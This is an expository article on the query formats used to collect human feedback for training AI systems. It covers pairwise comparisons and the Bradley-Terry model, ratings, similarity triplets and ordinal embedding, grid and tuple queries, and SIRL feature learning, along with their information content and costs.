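# Human feedback queries beyond pairwise preference: similarity triplets, adjustment queries and their costs

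## What a choice between two outputs tells a learner

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write down in advance what a good result looks like, such as a helpful reply to a question or a considerate way for a robot to clear a table. People called annotators give these judgments by answering queries, which are questions about the outputs with a fixed set of possible answers. By far the most common query is the pairwise comparison, in which the annotator sees two outputs and picks the better one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to two 2011 papers on learning from preferences. RLHF later became a central step in turning language models into chat assistants.

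Besides choosing between two outputs, annotators can judge which of two items is more like a third, move a slider until an item changes, correct an output by hand, put several outputs in order, or report how strongly they prefer one. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, call the pairwise comparison "just a very limited way to provide feedback". Whether the alternatives do better depends on how much a learner already gets from an ordinary comparison, which is easy to overestimate or underestimate.

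### From answers to a reward model

One answer concerns one pair. To learn anything general from it, researchers assume that the annotator attaches a hidden number, the utility, to every output, with higher numbers for better outputs. They then need a response model, a formula that turns utilities into the probability of each answer. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

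P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(u(A) - u(B))))

Here u(A) and u(B) are the two utilities and exp is the exponential function. If A has utility 2 and B has utility 1, A has a 73% chance of being chosen. If A's utility is 5 instead, the chance is 98%, but an annotator who picks A gives the same answer in both cases. Utilities of 102 and 101 also yield 73%, because only the difference enters the formula.

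The size of the gap shows only in how often annotators choose B, the lower-scoring output. Over a hundred comparisons, B would win about 27 times in the narrow case and about twice in the wide one. The Bradley-Terry model therefore infers distances from people's inconsistency. A perfectly consistent annotator would reveal the order of the outputs but not how far apart they are. Datasets seldom contain the same pair a hundred times, so in practice the estimate of the gap comes from pooling many similar pairs.

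A reward model does this pooling by learning from human answers to predict utility. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual design. Developers add a small layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number, the score. They run the model on the prompt with the chosen output and again on the prompt with the rejected output, then put the difference between the two scores through the Bradley-Terry formula. This gives the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's answer. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is large when the model is confident and wrong. If the model scores two outputs 5 and 1, the loss is 0.02 when the annotator chose the higher-scored output and 4.02 when the annotator chose the other. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over the whole collection.

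The finished reward model scores outputs in place of the annotators. Developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that score well, using far more scores than people could supply. InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, trained its reward model on comparisons from about 33,000 prompts. Tülu 3, a later, openly documented recipe, uses about a million preference pairs. Some algorithms skip the separate reward model and train the system on the pairs directly.

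All of this assumes the Bradley-Terry formula, which is convenient but which people's choices need not follow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, tested it on 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the replies of two language models. No set of scores, one per model, fit the observed win rates (p = 0.008). The misfit was small, and because the votes pool many voters and prompts, it need not reflect inconsistency in any one person.

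A small misfit can still produce the wrong ranking when outputs are close. Xing constructs a case with three outputs whose true utilities are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Suppose annotators have trouble seeing A's advantages, so A beats B and C only 60% of the time each, but easily see B's advantage over C, so B beats C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair. But when each pair comes up equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit orders the outputs by their total wins. Out of 200 comparisons each, B wins about 128 and A about 120, so the fitted model ranks B first.

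### How much one answer can carry

A learner, in the sense used here, is the program that revises its estimates of utility after each answer. An answer it could have predicted does not change those estimates. Information theory puts this in numbers. One bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, such as the result of a fair coin toss. When A wins with probability p, the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, is

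h(p) = -p log2(p) - (1 - p) log2(1 - p)

The entropy of the choice is 1 bit when p is 50% and falls on either side, to 0.84 at 73% and 0.13 at 98%. A choice between two outputs therefore cannot carry more than one bit, even if the outputs are long essays and the annotator spent an hour on them. Some interfaces add an "about equal" button, which raises the maximum to log2(3), about 1.58 bits.

Real answers fall short of the ceiling because part of the uncertainty comes from the annotator's own inconsistency, and resolving that part teaches the learner little about the utilities. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, calculate the expected gain as the learner's present uncertainty about the answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the utilities. This difference is the mutual information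 between the answer and the utilities. The table gives this value, calculated with the Bradley-Terry formula, for a learner in five states of knowledge.

| What the learner knows before asking | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Uncertainty left if it knew the utilities (bits) | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is 4; either output may be the better one | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
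| The gap is 1; either output may be the better one | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| The two outputs are equally good | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A is better by 4 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| A is better, by 1 or by 4 with equal chance | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

When two outputs are equally good, a person's choice between them is as unpredictable as possible but useless to the learner. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studied robots that learn a user's preferences by showing pairs of movements. A popular method of choosing pairs tried to rule out as many hypotheses as possible with each answer. A robot unsure whether its user likes speeds nearer 0 or 10 metres per second would then ask about 4.9 against 5.1, because that splits the range in half, even though nobody can tell the two speeds apart. The paper proved that a pair of identical options is optimal under this method. Mutual information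 gives that pair the lowest possible value, and favours pairs where the robot cannot predict the answer but the person finds it easy.

Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenter had set the angles, so the true gap on every trial is known. On average, one answer carried 0.33 bits about which bar was better and 0.0001 bits about by how much. The second figure is so small because the design made either bar equally likely to be the better one, which gave each answer a 50% chance whatever the size of the gap. Response times carried more information about the size of the gap, 0.035 bits per trial. People took an average of 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the widest gaps. Judging angles is a cleaner task than judging prose, and the figures for a preference task could differ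 a good deal.

### What the answer leaves out

The most obvious information missing from a choice between two outputs is how much better the preferred one is. *Perceptual adjustment queries and an inverted measurement paradigm for low-rank metric learning* (Xu, McRae and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of items that deserve scores of 1 and 2, 9 and 10, or 1 and 10, which all produce the same result in a pairwise comparison. Repeating the question helps only up to a point, because a near-even split of votes can have two causes. The two replies may be about equally good, which Xing calls hard because close, or one may contain a serious error that few annotators notice, which Xing calls hard because hidden. In Xing's model, the probability of a choice depends on the gap in quality multiplied by the attention it receives, and comparisons reveal only the product. More votes of the same kind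 estimate that product more precisely but never separate the gap from the attention. This is a serious limitation for anyone training a system to avoid subtle errors, since Bradley-Terry records a well-hidden error as a trivial one.

A comparison also doesn't show how an item ranks among all items, since one reply wins whether both are terrible or both are excellent. Chains of comparisons partly solve this. If A beats B and B beats C, the learner can put all three on one scale. But if no chain connects two groups of items, the learner can't determine the utilities of one group relative to the other. Language-model data often have this form, because annotators usually compare replies to the same prompt. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would then leave every predicted preference unchanged, so a raw reward score of 5 is not evidence that a reply is good enough to use.

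The recorded choice also leaves out the annotator's reason, so the data look the same whether an annotator preferred a reply because it was correct, longer or friendlier. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as an ambiguity in every training example, since the data do not show which qualities decided the preference or how much each one mattered. The learner has to infer this from correlations across many pairs, and can settle on the wrong quality. Kaufmann and colleagues link this risk to the small amount of information in each answer. Annotators can also have bad reasons for their choices. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that people may reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong.

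### Ratings, the usual alternative

Pairwise comparisons give ordinal answers, which express an order. A cardinal answer is a number. The familiar cardinal query is the rating, such as a mark out of 10 for a film. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of rating an image's relevance to a search from 0 to 100. With about a hundred possible values, one such rating could in principle carry up to 6.6 bits. A rating also places the item on a scale without reference to whichever item appeared beside it.

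In most of their seven online experiments, Shah and colleagues found that direct comparisons were both faster and less error-prone than comparisons derived from scores. They conclude that people do not compare two items by scoring each and then subtracting. If people did, ratings would always be at least as informative as comparisons, because two ratings determine which item scored higher and, by the data processing inequality, processing data cannot add information to it.

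The best-known problem with ratings is miscalibration, meaning that people use the same scale differently. If one annotator marks everything between 6 and 10 and another between 1 and 5, the first may give a weak essay 6 while the second gives a superb essay 5, and a learner that takes the numbers at face value will prefer the weak essay. Xu and colleagues add that one person's scale can drift over time, so the same annotator's marks from different days may not match. Ratings of popular items can also saturate. Once many items have the top mark, the scale can no longer separate them. Comparisons avoid these distortions because shifting or stretching a person's scale doesn't change the order of any two items. They are still subject to others, such as a habit of favouring the longer reply.

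### Effort, information and the number of answers

A query can be judged by its effort per answer, its information per answer and its sample complexity. The simplest measure of effort is the annotator's time in seconds, but Bıyık and colleagues would also let effort include how many similar questions the person has already answered and how hard the question is to interpret. The information per answer is the mutual information described above, in bits, and the number of possible answers sets only an upper limit on it. The sample complexity is the number of answers needed to reach a stated accuracy, and it depends on how fine a distinction the learner must draw.

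Xing gives lower bounds on the number of answers a learner needs to decide which of two outputs is better, with at most a 5% chance of error, when the answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Any method needs at least 4 answers if the outputs' utilities differ by 1, and at least 325 if they differ by 0.1. The requirement grows with the inverse square of the gap, and halving the annotators' attention has the same effect as halving the gap.

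Ratings allow more information per answer than comparisons, but extra noise can cancel that advantage. Shah and colleagues analysed this trade-off. If n ratings are spread evenly over d items, the average squared error per item is dσ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one rating. With 1,000 ratings of 100 items, each item gets ten, and averaging them cuts the variance to a tenth. The error from comparisons also shrinks in proportion to d/n, under a model similar to Bradley-Terry that assumes normally distributed noise. So which format is more accurate depends on the amount of noise, not the number of items. The theorem doesn't establish how much less noisy comparisons must be to give better estimates, because its upper and lower bounds on their error differ by a factor of at least 400,000. The paper's practical advice is more useful. It suggests trying both formats on a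 few items whose true values the researcher already knows.

Effort is just as hard to compare, because it depends on the material. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats comparisons as more laborious than ratings, since the annotator has to keep two items in mind, but the participants in Shah and colleagues' experiments were usually faster at comparing than scoring. Both can be right, because those participants judged circles, photographs and advertising taglines, which take a moment to absorb, whereas two long videos take twice as long to watch as one. Fageot and colleagues also question whether one must choose a single type of query. They simulated a fixed budget in which a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating and accuracy mattered most for the best items. At the largest budget, splitting it between the two queries brought the weighted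 correlation with the true scores above 0.9, against about 0.6 for either query alone.

A type of query that needs fewer answers can still take more of a person's time. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, taught a program to sort words into positive and negative ones. They timed real people on each kind of query and used simulated annotators to count the answers needed for 75% accuracy. Labelling a word positive or negative took 4.4 seconds, and the program needed 1,310 labels. Ranking four words and marking where the positive ones end took 17.3 seconds, and the program needed 191 rankings. Picking the most positive or most negative of four words and labelling it took 6.5 seconds, and the program needed 468 picks. In total, the labels took about 95 minutes, the picks 51, and the rankings 55 despite needing the fewest answers.

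## Similarity triplets: which of two items is closer to a third

A pairwise comparison ranks items on one scale, from worse to better. People also notice differences that don't make one item better than another, such as the difference between two genres of music. To learn how people see such items, researchers ask a similarity triplet: "is item A more like B or more like C?" Item A is the anchor. The answer is ordinal, like a choice between two outputs, but it compares distance rather than quality. Psychologists have long used this question under the name "method of triads". Machine-learning researchers use it to build image search tools, to group musicians by style and, more recently, to learn what people value in the behaviour of AI systems.

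A researcher could instead ask people to rate the similarity of A and B from 1 to 7, but similarity ratings are miscalibrated in the same way as quality ratings. Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, chose triplets partly to avoid reconciling people's scales and partly because triplets tire people less. A shared anchor also makes the question easier. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data*, rejected the more general question "is A closer to B than C is to D?" because it makes people compare the sizes of two unrelated differences.

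### What one answer fixes

Researchers assume that every item has a position in space, and that near points stand for similar items. Such an arrangement is an embedding, or less formally a map. When a person answers "B", the learner records

d(A,B) < d(A,C)

where d is the ordinary straight-line distance.

Suppose the learner knows where B and C lie on a flat map and wants to place A. The line that crosses the midpoint of BC at a right angle separates the points closer to B from those closer to C, so the answer shows which side A is on. With B at (0,0) and C at (4,0), the answer "B" means that A's first coordinate is below 2, but doesn't restrict the second. Asking about a different pair adds another line, and a few lines can enclose A in a small region. In three dimensions, the line becomes a plane. If the learner knows A and C but not B, the answer "B" means that B is inside the circle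 centered at A that passes through C.

Ten items on a flat map form 45 pairs, and a formula that Jamieson and Nowak use shows that the 45 lines, one per pair, cut the map into 916 regions. Each region corresponds to one ordering of the ten items by their distance from A. Ten items have 3.6 million orderings in all, so the flat map rules out nearly all of them. One answer carries at most one bit, so a learner needs about 10 well-chosen answers to find the right region, compared with about 22 if every ordering were possible. Jamieson and Nowak's companion paper, *Active Ranking Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011), describes a method that comes close to this minimum. For n items at known positions, the number of questions it asks grows with the number of dimensions times the logarithm of n.

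### Allowing for disagreement

Real answers conflict. When Tamuz and colleagues showed people random triplets of letters of the alphabet, two people gave the same answer 58% of the time, and coin tosses would have agreed 50% of the time. For neckties from an online shop the figure was 68%. A learner that treated every answer as a firm boundary would soon find that no position satisfied them all, so it needs a response model. Tamuz and colleagues proposed the crowd kernel:

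P(A more like B) = (d(A,C)² + μ) / (d(A,B)² + d(A,C)² + 2μ)

Here μ is a small positive constant that pulls the probability towards 50% when both items are very close to A. When μ is close to zero, only the ratio of the distances matters. If C's squared distance from A is twice B's, people choose B two times in three, whether the squared distances are 0.1 and 0.2 or 1 and 2. Tamuz and colleagues chose this form because many human senses seem to work by ratios.

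A second model is stochastic triplet embedding (STE), which Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg (2019), in *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding*, recommend to psychologists in a modified form:

P(A more like B) = exp(-d(A,B)²) / (exp(-d(A,B)²) + exp(-d(A,C)²))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with minus the squared distance from A in place of utility, so STE treats a triplet as a pairwise comparison in which "better" means "closer to A". The probability depends only on the difference between the squared distances. Squared distances of 0.1 and 0.2 give a 52% chance of choosing the closer item, while 1 and 2 give 73%. A modified form, t-STE, replaces the exponential with a curve that falls off more slowly, to make the map more robust to noisy answers.

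The two models can fit the same answers about equally well and still lead to very different questions. Tamuz and colleagues found this with a logistic model related to STE, and illustrate it with hair length. To decide whether someone's hair is 10 or 11 centimetres long, the logistic model would select a comparison with a bald person and someone whose hair is 21 centimetres long. If the hair is 10 centimetres long, the squared distances are 100 and 121, and the gap of 21 makes the answer almost certain under the STE formula, although no real person could judge it reliably. The crowd kernel gives a 55% chance that the bald person is judged closer, and would instead select a comparison with people whose hair is 10 and 11 centimetres long.

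### Fitting the map

Ordinal embedding turns the recorded answers into a position for each item. A program first places the items at random. It then uses the response model to calculate the probability of each answer and adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities, the same loss that developers use to train a reward model. It moves the points slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then recalculates the loss and moves them again until the loss stops falling.

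The program can settle on a poor arrangement that no small shift improves, so Haghiri and colleagues ran each fit from ten random starts and kept the best. The researcher must also choose the number of dimensions. Extra dimensions always help the map fit the answers it was built from, so they chose the smallest number that predicted held-out answers acceptably. *LORE* (2026) automates the choice by penalising extra dimensions during the fit. Lohaus, Hennig and von Luxburg (2019), in *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings*, check whether there are enough answers to trust the map by refitting it to many random subsets of them. An item that moves a lot between fits has an uncertain position.

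Rotating or mirroring a finished map changes no distances, so its axes have no built-in meaning. The map can still contain knowledge that a computer could not get from the items themselves. In the letter experiment, the program of Tamuz and colleagues never saw the images, only an ID number for each letter and the answers. A simple classifier using the resulting map correctly labeled 24 of 25 letters (y was left out) as vowels or consonants, getting only c wrong.

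### How many answers a map needs

Any of n items can be the anchor, and the other n - 1 items form (n - 1)(n - 2)/2 pairs, so there are n(n - 1)(n - 2)/2 possible triplets. That is 485,100 for 100 items and about 498.5 million for 1,000. Most are redundant, because a map with few dimensions has few coordinates to determine.

Jamieson and Nowak proved that any method for placing n items in D dimensions needs at least on the order of D n log n answers. Their proof adds items one at a time. An item that joins k others can fall into any of roughly k^(2D) regions, so at one bit per answer, placing it takes about 2D log2(k) answers. The total over all n items grows as D n log n. The proof assumes that people never err, that no two distances are equal, and that the items fit exactly into D dimensions. Jamieson and Nowak conjectured that on the order of D n log n answers would also be enough if a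 program chose each question based on earlier answers, and they supported this with a simulation of up to 30 items in one to three dimensions. *Revealing the Basis* (2018) later gave an algorithm proven to match the minimum, but it recovers the whole map only for certain "ideal" datasets.

Randomly chosen triplets do far worse by this standard. Jamieson and Nowak proved that a learner using them needs on the order of n³ answers, a constant fraction of all possible triplets. Every region of the map has at least D walls, and each wall corresponds to one particular question. Unless the learner has asked all of those questions, it can't distinguish the region from all its neighbours. With ten known items on a two-dimensional map, a learner that has asked 30 of the 45 possible questions at random has at most a 44% chance of having identified the region of an eleventh.

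That result is less discouraging for passive collection than it may sound, because it requires the map to agree with every possible triplet, including near-ties that hardly anyone would care about. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, relaxed this goal and allowed errors in the answers. They showed that on the order of D n log n random triplets are enough for a learner to predict new answers almost as well as the true map would. The guaranteed shortfall is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many answers. The guarantee doesn't require the learner to know the formula that governs people's errors.

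Recovering the distances themselves does require that formula. Each triplet compares one distance with another, so adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves all the comparisons unchanged. Jain and colleagues proved that the answers still determine this amount if there are more than D + 2 items, because with the wrong amount the items no longer fit into D dimensions. Their estimate approaches the true map as answers accumulate, but they give no rate for this last step.

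D n log n leaves out the constants, so it can't be used directly as the number of answers to collect. For 30 items in three dimensions, each within one unit of the centre, and the logistic loss, the bound requires about 35 million answers to guarantee an average loss within 0.1 of the true map's, although only 12,180 different triplets exist. In practice, Haghiri and colleagues suggest starting with between D n log2(n) and twice that number, then checking whether more answers reduce the error.

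They tried this on 100 distorted versions of one landscape photograph. For three dimensions, the rule gave about 2,000 triplets. Three people each answered 6,000 triplets chosen at random, and the best maps got about 15% of held-out answers wrong. To find out how much of this error came from inconsistent answers, they asked each person 2,000 triplets three times. Between 9% and 11% of the triplets got mixed answers, so they concluded that no map could get below about 10% error. That limit looks too high. Even if people answered every hard triplet at random, their three answers would be mixed only three-quarters of the time, so about 13% of the triplets would be hard. A perfect map would still match half of the answers to those, so its error would be at most about 7%.

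Evidence is mixed on whether choosing triplets strategically works better than picking them at random. In one test by Tamuz and colleagues, 10 random triplets plus 12 chosen ones per item worked as well as 35 random ones, but the advantage shrank when there were very few or very many answers. Haghiri and colleagues report that their laboratory tried several ways of choosing triplets over many years, and that random choice beat them all. Neither group found a saving close to the gap between n³ and n log n, which applies only to exact recovery.

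### A worked case: thirty words

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, mapped the meanings of 30 words, 15 for tools and 15 for reptiles and amphibians. Thirty items have 30 × 29 × 28 / 2 = 12,180 triplets. Eighteen online workers each answered 200 random triplets, giving 3,600 answers, about 30% of the possible number. The rule of thumb for three dimensions, 3 × 30 × log2(30), gives about 440, so the study collected roughly eight times as many. The researchers used the crowd kernel to fit a three-dimensional map to 90% of the answers. The map correctly predicted 75% of the remaining 360, the same as the average agreement between people.

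A map can predict people's choices more often than two people agree with each other. If 85 people in 100 choose B on every triplet, two people picked at random agree only about 75% of the time, but a map that always predicts B is right 85% of the time. At that level of agreement between people, the best possible score is between 75% and 85%, depending on how disagreement is spread over the triplets.

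The 75% score is also weak evidence that the map captures fine detail. In 52% of the possible triplets, one option belongs to the anchor's category and the other doesn't, as when the anchor is a lizard and the options are a snake and a hammer. If people always matched the category in these triplets and chose at random in the rest, a map that only separated tools from reptiles would score 76%. The fitted map separated the two categories strongly but showed little structure within them. A researcher who wants to know how people sort snakes from lizards would do better to draw triplets from within one category.

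The study also compared triplets with ratings. Ten other workers each rated the similarity of all 435 pairs of words from 1 to 7, for a total of 4,350 ratings. The researchers judged both maps against a third, built from the properties that Dutch-speaking Belgians had attributed to the same items. Distances in the triplet map explained 96% of the variation in the third map's distances, and those in the rating map explained 84%. Triplets therefore did better with fewer answers, but the test covered only 30 words, and the broad split between tools and reptiles probably accounts for much of both figures.

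### Covering new items: the Mahalanobis distance

An ordinal embedding gives positions only to the items it was built from. Tamuz and colleagues needed 30 to 40 triplets per item, and adding a new item to an existing embedding cost them about $0.15. That is cheap for a shop with 300 neckties, but a language model writes a new reply almost every time, and collecting triplets for each one isn't feasible.

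The way round this is to describe every item by measurable features and to learn how much each feature matters. *Active Perceptual Similarity Modeling with Auxiliary Information* (2015) is one attempt to combine triplet answers with features in this way. The simplest version learns a Mahalanobis distance. If x and y are the lists of feature values for two items, the distance is

d_M(x,y) = √((x - y)ᵀ M (x - y))

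M is a square table of numbers, a matrix, with one row and one column per feature, and ᵀ means that the list of differences is laid on its side for the multiplication. M must be symmetric and must never produce a negative number under the root, a property that mathematicians call positive semidefinite. With two features the squared distance is

m11(x1 - y1)² + 2·m12(x1 - y1)(x2 - y2) + m22(x2 - y2)²

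The numbers m11 and m22 are the weights of the two features. The number m12 allows differences in both features together to count for more or less than the sum of their separate contributions. If m11 and m22 are 1 and m12 is 0, the formula gives the ordinary distance.

Triplet answers narrow down these weights. Take three cups described by height and redness. B differs from A by two units of height and has the same colour, while C differs from A by one unit of redness and has the same height. The squared distances from A are then 4·m11 for B and m22 for C. If people find A more like B, then 4·m11 is smaller than m22, so redness counts more than four times as heavily as height. Each further answer rules out more of the possible matrices.

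To allow for inconsistent answers, a program puts d_M into a response model and adjusts M to lower the loss. With the STE formula this is easier than ordinal embedding, because the squared distance is a weighted sum of the entries in M and the program cannot get stuck at a false low point of the loss. For p features, M has p(p + 1)/2 separate entries however many items there are, so 10 features give 55 entries and 50 features give 1,275. When a new item arrives, the program measures its features and calculates its distance from any other item without asking people any more questions. Xu and colleagues learn a matrix of this kind from slider positions instead of triplets.

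This approach depends on the features. If people judge sofas by how comfortable they look and no feature records that, no choice of M can account for it. For this reason, Tamuz and colleagues preferred to learn from people's judgments alone, and they gave whether a joke is funny as another property that software of the time could not measure. A single M also applies the same weights to every item, so it can't represent someone who attends to colour when comparing fruit but ignores it when comparing cars.

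### Asking about several items at once

Once a person has looked at an anchor and two options, looking at one or two more takes relatively little extra effort. Wilber, Kwak and Belongie (2014), in *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons*, used this to collect triplets faster. They showed workers one photograph of food beside a grid of others and asked them to mark those that "taste most similar". If a worker marks k of n pictures, each marked picture is closer to the anchor than each unmarked one, which gives k(n - k) triplets, or 48 when 4 of 16 are marked.

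The table shows part of their results for 100 photographs. The researchers paid one cent per screen regardless of grid size, so a dollar bought 100 screens. Error is the share of triplets on which a map built from those screens disagreed with a reference map built from all the answers in the study. The bits column gives the most information one screen could carry, calculated from the number of possible responses.

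| Task | Triplets per screen | Most bits per screen | Median seconds | Error after $1 | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 1 of 4 | 3 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 0.47 | $10.09 |
| Mark 1 of 16 | 15 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 0.41 | $5.36 |
| Mark 4 of 8 | 16 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 0.27 | $4.71 |
| Mark 4 of 12 | 32 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 0.24 | $4.15 |
| Mark 4 of 16 | 48 | 10.8 | 9.6 | 0.23 | $3.76 |

The study gathered 189,519 different triplets for $158.30. Wilber and colleagues calculated that collecting the same number one at a time would have cost $2,627.63. But a grid triplet is less informative than a single random one. The 48 triplets from one screen all share one anchor, and they can't carry 48 bits because a worker has only 1,820 ways to mark 4 pictures of 16. Some pictures also turned up in far more triplets than others. A fairer measure of the saving is the cost of maps of similar quality. The 16-picture grid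 produced a map for $0.75 that was about as good as one made from $5.00 of random triplets.

Much of that saving came from lower pay for the workers, which fell to $3.76 an hour on the largest grid. The $0.75 bought 75 large screens, or about 12 minutes of work. The $5.00 would have bought 500 single triplets, which would take 20 minutes at the 2.4 seconds each that workers took in the study by Tamuz and colleagues, or 30 minutes at the 3.6 seconds of the smallest grid. The grid therefore still saves working time, but by a factor of about two, compared with nearly seven for money. The comparison has two further weaknesses. Wilber and colleagues could not afford to collect single triplets from people, so they drew them from the reference map, and the lack of human error in those answers favours single triplets. But the reference map itself came from grid answers, which may favour the grid.

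In the tuple query from *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning* (Canal, Fenu and Rozell, 2019), a person ranks several items by closeness to an anchor, whereas marking 4 of 16 pictures leaves the four unordered. Four items have 24 possible orders, so ranking them can give up to 4.6 bits, against 1 bit for a triplet. To fit the map, the program splits each ranking into triplets made of the anchor and two adjacent items. The order B, C, D, E gives three triplets: B is closer than C, C is closer than D, and D is closer than E.

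InfoTuple and the adaptive method of Tamuz and colleagues both choose each query by mutual information. The method of Tamuz and colleagues measures only the information an answer gives about the anchor, while InfoTuple measures the information it gives about every item in the query.

Canal and colleagues tested it in simulation and on people, with more than 7,000 online workers answering 192,000 queries about 3,000 photographs of food. They measured how accurately the maps predicted 1,200 held-out triplets, and plotted accuracy against total answering time. Chosen queries beat random ones, and chosen queries with five items beat chosen triplets. In a separate test with random queries of up to ten items, answering time rose modestly up to seven items, including the anchor, and steeply after that.

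### Alike in one respect, different in another

A similarity triplet can have two reasonable answers, because the question doesn't specify how the items should be compared. A red car is like a red apple in colour, but like a blue car in being a car. Tamuz and colleagues met this problem with faces. Asked whether a white man is more like a black man or a white woman, some people will go by sex, others by skin colour, and others will find the question impossible. Workers complained about such tasks and often asked what the researchers meant by similarity.

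Pooling many people's answers produces a compromise. If 60% of people compare the car by type and 40% by colour, the fitted map will place the red car somewhat nearer to the blue car. This is a fair summary of the group but may not match any one person's view. An even split is harder to interpret, because it occurs both when everyone is unsure and when two camps confidently disagree. Asking the same people about the same triplets twice would distinguish these cases, since people who are certain would repeat their answers. Tamuz and colleagues instead assumed, for simplicity, that all their users were alike.

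Any map also has a geometric limit that averaging can't remove. The distance from B to C is at most the distance from B to A plus the distance from A to C. If the red car lies one unit from the apple and one unit from the blue car, the apple and the blue car can be at most two units apart, even if people see nothing in common between them. The limit holds however many dimensions the map has, and it also applies to a Mahalanobis distance.

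The simplest remedy is to state in the question which kind of similarity matters. For neckties, Tamuz and colleagues told workers that a shopper wanted the tie at the top but it was out of stock, and asked them to click the best substitute. For faces, they suggested asking which of two people one would be more likely to mistake for a third at a distance. Their evidence that specific wording helps is anecdotal, since they ran no experiment on it. A map built from a specific question may also not suit other purposes, so a map of which ties a shopper would accept as substitutes may not help someone sorting ties by period.

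Canal and colleagues argue that extra items, like wording, can indicate which kind of similarity to judge. If a green van and a white lorry are added to the options for the red car, most of the options are vehicles, which may lead people to rank by type. In their data, answers to five-item queries agreed better with the map fitted to them than triplet answers did with theirs (p = 0.007, with over 80,000 queries of each size). They suggest that context explains the difference, but did not test that explanation separately. If they are right, a drawback is that the kind of similarity people judge would depend on which items happen to share a screen, so the apple and the blue car could swap ranks from one screen to the next.

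## Using similarity answers to learn what people value in AI behaviour

A map built from similarity triplets shows which items are alike, but not which are good. Annotators might judge one robot movement to be more like a second than a third whether all three are excellent or terrible. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore class similarity queries as a way to learn a representation (the features a model works with) rather than a reward.

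Researchers have bridged this gap in two ways. One is to learn features from similarity answers, then use a smaller number of pairwise comparisons to find out how a person values those features. The other is to treat each preference as a judgment about which option is more similar to the person's ideal, which is never shown.

### Learning the features first

A reward model trained on raw data must use the same comparisons to learn both which features matter and how much weight to give each. For a robot arm, the raw data are the positions of every joint at every moment. With few comparisons, the model can base its rewards on a joint angle that happened to correlate with the preferred movements.

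*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) separates learning which features matter to a person from learning what that person prefers. Its example is a home robot that carries coffee to the table. On some days the owner wants the robot to keep a favourite mug low in case it slips, and on others to keep a full mug away from the laptop. The preference changes, but the features behind it, such as height above the table and distance from the laptop, stay the same.

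In a SIRL query, the annotator watches three movements and picks the two most similar. Since there are three possible answers, a query can provide up to 1.58 bits of information. If the annotator picks P and Q over N, the program records two triplets: P is more similar to Q than to N, and Q is more similar to P than to N.

A neural network turns each movement into six numbers, and the program trains it with the triplet loss:

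loss = max(d(P,Q) - d(P,N) + α, 0)

Here d is the squared distance between two movements' sets of numbers, and α is a margin. With a margin of 1, distances of 2 for d(P,Q) and 5 for d(P,N) give a loss of 0, while distances of 2 and 2.5 give a loss of 0.5. The program adds the same expression with P and Q swapped. Training pulls P and Q together and pushes N away until N is farther by at least the margin. Because the network takes the movement itself as input, it can also place movements that nobody has judged.

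The program then freezes the network and collects pairwise comparisons from one person. A small reward model takes the six numbers as input and learns that person's utilities with the Bradley-Terry formula.

Bobu and colleagues first tested this on simulated annotators in two settings, a small grid and a robot arm above a table. A single movement of the arm is a list of 2,037 numbers. The simulated annotator judged the arm's movements by four features: height above the table, whether the hand stayed upright, distance from the laptop and closeness to a person. The researchers compared SIRL with four other sources of features:

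- a network that learned to compress and reconstruct movements without any human answers
- a network trained on the preferences of one simulated person who weighted all features equally
- networks trained on the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated people
- a network with random weights and no training

The networks trained on preferences got as many answers as SIRL. With 1,000 answers, SIRL's features gave the best estimates of the four true features, and reward models built on them best predicted the preferences of 20 new simulated people. With only 100 answers about the arm, the reward models built on SIRL alone did no better than chance. The untrained network often beat the networks trained on preferences, which Bobu and colleagues suggest had learned features that only happened to correlate with the preferences they saw.

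In the study with real people, ten participants, most with a technical background, each answered 100 similarity queries and then 100 preference queries about the arm. Only height above the table and distance from the laptop mattered, and the researchers described both in advance. They also gave each participant a scenario that fixed the preference, such as smoke in the kitchen, which meant the arm should stay high.

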